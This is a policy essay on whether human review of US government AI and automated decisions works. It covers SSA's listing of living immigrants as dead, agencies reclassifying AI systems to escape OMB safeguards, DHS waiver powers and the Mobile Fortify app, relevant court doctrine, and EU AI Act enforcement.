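Greg Pearre, who oversaw several hundred of the agency's technology staff, had told Coulter that the plan was illegal, cruel and likely to hit the wrong people. Two days after the entries, security guards walked him out of the building. The Washington Post's *Trump administration overrode Social Security staff to list immigrants as dead* reports that the agency put him on paid leave. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* (2025) calls this a termination, but the Post did not report a firing.

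Even the acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, thought the plan was illegal, according to the Post's sources, but he agreed to it after the homeland security secretary intervened. Axios' *Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool* (2025) reported that the agency renamed the file the "Ineligible Master File". The White House told the Post that everyone on the list had links to terrorism or crime. The list included a 13-year-old, and agency staff who checked some of the youngest people on it found no sign of crimes.

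Later that month DHS sent a second list, with 2.7 million names. At 1.75 minutes a record, ten reviewers would have needed more than four years to review it. A colleague of Schofield's looked at a random sample of 25 people on it. None of them was dead, and the vast majority were citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Schofield refused again. He suggested a code that would flag the records without marking anyone as dead, although people would still have had to go to a Social Security office to sort out the problem. By his account, he then heard a DOGE associate who had moved to DHS say on speakerphone that the people listed would either leave the country or face arrest when they came to prove they were alive. His superiors excluded him from further discussion of the list.

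This time SSA seems not to have added the 2.7 million names, based on its own account in The Washington Post's *Trump officials planned to mark 2.7 million living people as dead*. In early June 2025 it also changed its records so that people on the first list no longer appeared as dead. Schofield's refusal and his sample may have helped, but by then the first list had also brought bad publicity and a court complaint, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

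### Where a refused case goes

Schofield could withhold his own office's work but had no way to stop others from changing the database. In February 2025 SSA staff had warned managers that anyone with the right permissions could mark a person as dead without proof. The managers considered requiring some evidence, according to the Post, but did nothing before April. A compulsory field for a death certificate might have stopped the first list more effectively than Schofield's refusal did, though someone could still have ordered a technician to remove the field.

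Superiors can also change who has access. In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM, the federal personnel office, had broken privacy law by giving DOGE staff broad access to personnel records. Meanwhile, the career employees who administered OPM's databases temporarily lost their own access, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*.

A required reviewer is in a similar position if her manager can send a rejected file to someone else. Suppose five of the ten reviewers would reject every cut under the April rule, and the manager may reassign each rejected file until someone approves it. Half of the first decisions would be refusals, but every cut would still go through. The OMB memoranda do not forbid this, and the "authority" that Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires does not clearly rule it out.

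An agency could prevent this by making a rejection on legal grounds final unless a named superior reverses it in writing. The superior could still get his way, as Emil Bove did, but he would have to sign the decision himself.

A power to halt the whole system, like the EU's stop button, could let one mistaken reviewer hold up 12,000 decisions a week. If each of the ten reviewers halted it wrongly once a year, the system would stop about every five weeks. A halt that expired after two working days, unless a senior lawyer extended it, would limit the damage, but a determined agency head could simply wait for it to expire.

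### What can happen to the person who refuses

Pearre's removal was probably a warning to his colleagues. Diaz left abruptly within two weeks of agreeing with Schofield that the request was illegal, and Schofield believes she did not leave by choice. The White House press secretary told the Post that anyone who disagreed with the administration's policies "can find a new job". Schofield did not speak out publicly until June 2026, about eight months after he retired. None of the people he asked would confirm his account on the record.

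Most federal employees can challenge their removal before an independent body, the Merit Systems Protection Board. On 3 June 2026 President Trump took this right away from about 8,000 of them by moving their posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. About 97 per cent of these posts are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale, according to figures that Bednar cites. The Economic Policy Institute notes that the grounds for removal include "subversion of presidential directives". Their whistleblower complaints go to their own agency instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel (Chaedrol, 2026, *Trump moves senior career officials to Schedule F without civil service protections*).

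Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* reports the administration's argument that officials should respond to elected leaders, and that job protections have helped some of them resist the president's agenda. It also reports the opposing argument, that making staff easier to fire will make a professional workforce less independent.

A benefits clerk is usually well below GS-15, so the order does not cover her. It does cover some of the people whose support she would need, including division heads, chief information officers and policy lawyers. If she rejects 1,200 cuts as unlawful, her division head can now lose his job for backing her. The lawyer who confirms that she is right may face the same risk.

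The administration may also extend the order to more employees. OPM first expected to move about 50,000, and Bednar thinks the administration chose a smaller group of senior posts because it would be easier to defend in court. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Civil Service Jolt Crafted With Eye on Legal Challenges* likewise explains that senior staff often deal directly with policy, while junior staff mostly carry it out. The plaintiffs in one of several lawsuits argue in Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) that the law lets the president exempt political appointees but not career staff. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the new category.

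Employees outside it are not entirely safe either. The administration has dismissed some officials under the president's Article II powers instead of following civil service law. In June 2026 a federal appeals court agreed to have all its judges hear a challenge to such dismissals (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October Judge Jesse Furman held that these dismissals violate both civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Another judge has since allowed a fired immigration judge to contest the dismissal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). Immigration judges decide individual cases, so that lawsuit may be a better guide to a reviewer's prospects than the fight over senior posts.

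A dismissed reviewer who eventually wins in court may get her job back, but by then someone else will have dealt with her files. The fear of a long dispute may be enough to keep her quiet. Suppose this fear halves each person's chance of refusing, from 2 per cent to 1. Among 200 officials acting independently, the chance that at least one refuses falls only from 98 to 87 per cent. Among five reviewers, it falls by half, from 10 to 5 per cent.

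## Who can set the requirement aside, and who can enforce it

In the United States, each agency decides for itself whether the rules on human review cover its AI system. If it decides they don't, even a reviewer with enough time, real authority and a secure job achieves nothing. The agency also grants its own waivers and usually holds the only evidence of whether its reviewers read the files. There are decent reasons for this, since the agency's staff know its software best and OMB could hardly inspect thousands of systems. But it means that a safeguard that might be needed against an agency head's unlawful order depends on people who answer to that agency head.

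### How many systems count as high-impact

Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The count excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies classed 12 per cent of these uses, roughly 430, as high-impact. In 2024, they classed about 16 per cent as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, the two older categories.

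The lower share doesn't prove that agencies were avoiding the label. If the percentages are right, the number of systems in the riskier categories rose from about 340 to about 430. NASA also increased the total by reporting 425 uses, up from 18, after it began to include research projects. It now has only one high-impact use.

More worryingly, agencies decided that 110 uses in a presumed high-impact category were not high-impact, about one for every four uses that kept the label. Many agencies explained that the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that she found this definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, would prefer to ask whether the system is part of the decision-making process at all. That question is easier to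 answer for the housing software that marks a tenant as "probably ineligible". Her test would also cover many harmless tools, perhaps including the one that only sorts claims by postcode.

### When a claim of review replaces the safeguards

Under OPM's hiring guidance of August 2026, an agency can generally take an AI system out of the high-impact category if an official reviews the record independently instead of ratifying the output.

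OPM director Scott Kupor explains in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) that the test is "functional, not formal". An agency has to ask what actually justifies the decision, and it can't rely on its own claim that somebody reviewed the output. The documents must show that the justification came from the official's judgment.

Kupor sets conditions for software that screens résumés. The software must identify the documents behind each conclusion. The official must look at the whole application as well as the software's summary, and must be able to reach the same result from the source documents. The agency must check the software's accuracy by sampling, with particular attention to decisions that would eliminate an applicant. If an official's written reasons only restate the software's reasons, the use is high-impact. The use is also high-impact if nobody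 can trace a score to the applicant's own answers, even if an official certifies the score.

This describes real review much better than either OMB memorandum does. A benefits clerk who worked this way would probably catch the mistaken identity in March. She might also question the April rule against tenants who had appealed, because Kupor expects the official to evaluate the decision's logic as well as its data.

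Once an agency decides that its officials review independently, M-25-21 no longer requires it to test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it or train its operators. An agency can therefore avoid these steps by claiming that its officials' review is independent, even though the steps are the most likely way to find out whether it is.

Kupor partly guards against this. An official must document the decision and notify the chief AI officer, and hiring records must remain open to audit whatever the classification. OPM also plans to include AI-assisted steps in its oversight of agencies' hiring. Its model text for agencies includes a promise to reconsider the classification if tests or audits show that the review isn't working as described. But M-25-21 does not require those tests outside the high-impact category, and the guidance gives applicants no right to demand them.

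Suppose an agency's software rejects 1,500 job applicants. An official can write "independently reviewed" in every file whether they spend ten minutes on each application or accept each rejection after thirty seconds. The longer review takes 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, and the shorter one takes twelve and a half hours.

An auditor could tell them apart with little work. She would draw fifty rejected applications at random and have a second official decide them from the documents, without seeing the software's output. If the software were wrong about one applicant in ten and the first official had approved all its decisions, the chance that the sample contained none of its mistakes would be about 0.5 per cent. The second official would need only a little over eight hours, so the test could reasonably be a condition of leaving the high-impact category.

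OPM thinks the larger problem is excessive caution. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, argues that an employee who tries AI risks being accused of misusing it, while others in the agency benefit from faster hiring. Without clear guidance, many people do nothing. Starr puts the average time to hire at 87 days, against a target of 80, and points out that a slow process hurts applicants too. He also describes a use where AI clearly helps without deciding anything. Software highlights the relevant lines of a résumé for an official who still reads the whole application. This might cut a ten-minute review to five, but the agency would save much more time if the official read only the highlighted lines.

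Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the guidance generally a positive step because it tells agencies clearly how to classify their systems, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). He was more worried about software that evaluates individual applicants, because its summaries and recommendations can strongly influence who gets a job even if the agency concludes that they are not a principal basis for the decision. He added that a high-impact label only requires sensible precautions and doesn't stop an agency from using the tool. Kupor makes the same point in the guidance, which weakens the case for working so hard to avoid the label.

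### What agencies had done by the deadline

M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to make their high-impact systems comply or stop using them. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported what it learned in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; withdrew or retired four |
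| Labor | Reported one high-impact use; said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed its independent review as incomplete |
| State | Met some requirements for two high-impact uses; gave no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use still fell short |
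| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update |

The deadline clearly had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has most of the government's high-impact uses of AI, published details on its safeguards for all 90 in operation. Some of the reclassifications were probably also right. The Department of Energy's two systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and few people's rights are likely to depend on them.

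Still, an agency sheds the same duties by moving a system out of the category as by stopping it, and moving it is much easier. M-25-21 assigns nobody outside the executive branch to check whether the new label is correct. It also sets no penalty for missing the deadline, although OMB can pressure agencies in other ways, including through their budgets.

Agencies hardly used waivers. The Department of Energy reported one, in which its chief AI officer waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. But the department classed the tool as not high-impact, so the requirement it waived apparently didn't apply. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common and thinks they could reveal how well agencies are managing the risks. At present agencies have little need for them, because reclassifying a tool as not high-impact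 removes every requirement at once, and agencies don't have to report the change to OMB within 30 days.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its update in July, about three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that the department had more than 50 high-impact uses and had changed the status of several. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) reclassified an identity app for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and erased the safeguard information it had previously published. ICE moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to the pilot stage, where the full requirements don't apply, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, which had all read "in progress".

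DHS did raise an airport screening tool to high-impact, and it gave details of the tool's safeguards. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond during their immigration cases. DHS also downgraded a search tool for visa records, explaining that the tool's output was not a principal basis for any decision. Tom Bowman of CDT considers a written reason like this the minimum for any downgrade. He complained that "the file gets thinner" as soon as DHS decides a system is less risky.

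### A face scan on the street

Mobile Fortify, a phone app for immigration officers, shows how long a high-impact system can operate before anyone completes its safeguards. An officer photographs a person's face or scans their fingerprints, and the app searches government records for possible matches and displays the person's details. DHS lists the app as in use since May 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*.

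The public learned of the app from emails leaked to the news site 404 Media that summer. 404 Media later published internal documents stating that people could not refuse a scan, according to Dnews' Greek report *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό*. In November 2025, a coalition of advocacy groups complained in EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025) that ICE had done no privacy impact assessment specifically for the app, although an internal analysis had found that the app needed one.

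By January 2026 officers had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*. ICE's inventory entry from early 2026, as copied by the website DHS AI Explorer, listed testing, the impact assessment, the independent review, the fail-safe and the appeal process as "in progress". This did not yet breach M-25-21, whose deadline was some weeks away. But if the app gave a false match once in every thousand uses, officers would already have seen about a hundred false matches, with no finished appeal process for the people concerned.

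DHS defends the app as a lawful tool that helps officers verify identity and immigration status accurately. Officials told reporters that it had led officers to detain fewer people with legal status. That is possible, since an officer who can confirm someone's status on the spot has less reason to detain them. Checking the claim would require data on stops made with and without the app.

In June 2026 La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes* reported that DHS still classified the app as high-impact and was working out its effects. That was two months after the deadline for finishing the assessment, obtaining a waiver or stopping use of the app. DHS also said that officers use the results only for reference, confirm them with other information, and never treat them as the sole or principal basis for enforcement.

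The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a system is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision. DHS may have applied the safeguards out of caution. But if it later wants to remove the app from the high-impact category, as it did with the travellers' app, it already has a written justification.

Whether that justification is true depends on what officers do in the street. The officer who takes the photograph also reviews the match, often in seconds and with the person standing in front of him. He can ask for documents, but a high-confidence match may lead him to distrust any document that contradicts it.

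The plan to give such technology to local police makes this harder. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reports on a DHS document describing the plan. The app, which observers believe to be Mobile Fortify, would search more than 250 million records. It would then give the officer either an instruction not to detain the person under ICE's authority or a reference code for getting more information from ICE, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. More than 1,000 local agencies could receive the app. A deputy with a reference code has even less evidence to review than a federal officer who can see the match.

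In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued DHS, arguing that the app goes far beyond what Congress has allowed. House Democrats introduced a bill that would restrict such apps to identification at ports of entry and, FedScoop reported, let them store data for no more than twelve hours.

Outsiders knew enough to object partly because of privacy threshold analyses, short forms that describe what a new system does with personal data. Wired later reported that in December 2025 the DHS privacy office ordered staff to label all future analyses as drafts, which would exempt them from disclosure under freedom of information law. DHS removed several career officials who questioned whether this was legal, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts exempt from disclosure*. If the report is accurate, these officials challenged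 an order, as Danielle Sassoon did in the Adams case, and did so to protect records that let outsiders see what an agency's software does.

### A waiver that reaches prohibited uses

The revised DHS directive of September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive "any requirement of this Directive and implementing policy, including prohibited uses", as MeriTalk quotes it. The officer must coordinate with other officials, consider the circumstances and record the technical and operational reasons. A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy".

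Since January 2025, the directive has prohibited relying on AI output as the sole basis for an arrest, a search, a civil penalty or the denial of a benefit. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* lists other prohibitions, including improper profiling and "unlawful or improper" large-scale surveillance. The 2026 revision also narrows the duty of human oversight from any significant or final decision that involved AI to high-impact uses only. A doubtful classification of a use as not high-impact can therefore remove the human reviewer as well as the testing.

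Critics think the legal limit provides very little restraint. Bowman objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that a waiver needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects any competent chief AI officer could explain away a conflict with other policies. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) quotes both.

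The limit does protect some of the prohibitions. If DHS waived the ban on unlawful surveillance, the surveillance would still be unlawful. But DHS could waive the part of the ban that covers lawful but "improper" surveillance. That may soon matter, because in September ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would allow it to monitor a million people and identify potential crime or fraud in advance. ICE said it would assess any AI in the contract for consistency with the directive.

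The chief AI officer at DHS can waive the ban on using AI as the sole basis for an arrest or the denial of a benefit. That waiver alone can't remove the human oversight that M-25-21 requires for high-impact systems, because M-25-21 counts as government-wide policy. But M-25-21 lets the same officer waive its requirements for a particular system, so one official could sign both waivers. The second would have to be reported to OMB and summarized publicly.

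A waiver for one system can stay in a file, whereas a repeal of the prohibitions would change a text that outsiders can compare with the old version. A defender of the directive could still say that the new waiver power changes less than it seems to, because DHS wrote the prohibitions and could have repealed them at any time. A waiver also requires written reasons and leaves the prohibitions in place for all other systems.

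The phrase "consistent with law" also does not specify who decides what the law requires. The department's own lawyers or the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel decide first. In June 2026, that office concluded that long-standing guidelines on fair employee selection were unlawful, and OPM removed them from the federal hiring regulations the following month. The opinion did not concern AI, but it shows how an executive branch interpretation can change what agencies must do before a judge considers it.

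### Why courts rarely look behind a signature

If a tenant suspects that a clerk never read her file, American courts usually won't let her question the clerk under oath. They refuse because of two Supreme Court decisions in a long dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged an order in which the Secretary of Agriculture had set their maximum fees. They claimed that he had signed it without hearing or reading their evidence. The Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if this was true, because the law entitled the firms to a full hearing and "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could sift and summarise the evidence, but the person who made the decision had to consider it.

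When the dispute came back to court, the firms questioned the Secretary at length about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court ruled that he should never have been questioned about this. It reasoned that nobody may cross-examine a judge about how she reached her judgment, and that officials who decide cases deserve similar respect.

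Where the law requires a real hearing, rubber-stamping a decision is unlawful, but the person affected can seldom question the official to prove it happened. This limit on questioning is justified because, if every losing party could question the official, agencies would have time for little else and officials would become wary of asking colleagues for advice. Under *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a court may order such questioning only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or where the agency made no findings that explain its decision.

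Software may make it easier to use the first exception. Suppose a log shows that a clerk approved 500 cuts in 25 minutes, or one every three seconds. Anyone could conclude that she didn't read the files without asking what she was thinking. The tenant's lawyer could argue that the log is evidence of what the agency did, and that the 1941 decision protects only what its officials thought. The agency would probably reply that the log isn't part of the official record of the decision. The lawyer's argument also depends on the agency admitting that the log exists, because a tenant who has only one letter has no way of knowing.

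An older immigration case is closer to the situation of a reviewer with a recommendation on her screen. The attorney general had circulated a list of people he wanted to deport, and Joseph Accardi was on it. Regulations required the Board of Immigration Appeals to use its own discretion, and Accardi claimed that it had followed the list instead. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held that he should have a chance to prove this. At the hearing, the trial judge found that the board's members had made up their own minds, and the Supreme Court upheld that finding in 1955.

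A claimant could use the same argument against reviewers who follow software. She would need a binding regulation that requires an official to exercise independent judgment, because courts rarely enforce internal guidance. The OMB memoranda and OPM's hiring guidance expressly create no rights for the public.

It is usually easier to challenge the rule than the review. The April tenant doesn't have to prove that anyone rubber-stamped her file, because the rule itself contradicts the statute. Two recent cases that did not involve AI decisions show that such challenges still succeed against the federal government. In one, a federal judge in Washington struck down a Justice Department policy of checking states' voter rolls against immigration databases, reasoning that the voting laws the policy relied on exist to protect the right to vote (Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status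 Banned*).

In October 2026 Judge Amir Ali blocked a DHS policy that had stopped the collection of fingerprints from detained immigrants applying for visas or residency. They could not travel to an appointment, yet the government could reject their applications for missing it. Ali found the policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the usual American test for a decision that an agency hasn't properly explained. Financial Express' *US court blocks Trump govt’s policy restricting detained immigrants* reports that the policy effectively denied relief to a whole category of people whatever their eligibility. The April rule has much the same effect on tenants who appealed.

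This kind of claim might become easier as agencies use more AI. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes concerns that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. An agency that can't explain a decision risks losing in court. But courts can only review decisions that somebody challenges, and the six detainees who challenged the fingerprint policy sued four months after it began.

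Courts can also examine what evidence an official had without examining his thoughts. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the case when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, alleging that the detective had relied on the match alone, against department policy. In November 2026 Judge Chad Meredith let the suit proceed and held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective immunity.

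Osorio still has to prove his account. If other courts adopt the ruling, it would limit what DHS can waive, because an arrest on a match alone would then be inconsistent with law even if the chief AI officer had signed a waiver. The ruling also gives police officers a personal reason to check a match before acting on it. But the detective worked for a city, and the Supreme Court has made it very hard to sue federal officers for damages over constitutional violations, including in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), a case about a Border Patrol agent. An ICE officer who made the same mistake with Mobile Fortify would have much less to fear from a lawsuit by the person he arrested.

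### Outside supervision in the EU

The AI Act requires each member state to appoint market surveillance authorities, outside the agency using the AI, to supervise AI systems. These authorities must act independently and can demand documents, investigate a system and order its withdrawal. For most police and migration systems, the data protection authority or a similarly independent body does this work. Anyone who believes an agency has broken the Act can complain to the authority. Once the high-risk rules apply, a person affected by a decision can ask the agency to explain the system's role in it.

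An agency can't waive the duty of oversight for itself. Article 46 is the closest equivalent to an American waiver. It lets a supervisory authority permit the use of a high-risk system before the system has passed the required conformity checks, for exceptional reasons such as public security. In an emergency, the police can start using the system before they request permission. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it and discard the results.

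Fines are a weaker part of the scheme when applied to governments. Under Article 99, a provider or deployer that breaches its duties on high-risk systems can be fined up to 15 million euros or, for a company, 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. But each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. Only the EU's institutions have a common rule, with fines of up to 750,000 euros for most breaches.

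The GDPR also lets member states decide whether public authorities can be fined, and they have decided differently. German federal law rules out GDPR fines against public authorities. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros in 2021 for unlawfully processing the nationality of childcare benefit applicants. Under the AI Act, two agencies whose human review fails in the same way could likewise face a large fine in one country and none in another.

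The difference may matter less than it seems, because a fine on a ministry moves public money from one account to another, and the official who gave the order doesn't pay it. An order to stop using the housing software would do more for the tenants, because it could suspend all 10,000 April cuts. A supervisor can issue such an order even where the law exempts the agency from fines. But the supervisor has to find out about the problem first, and a national government that dislikes its supervisor can keep it short of staff.
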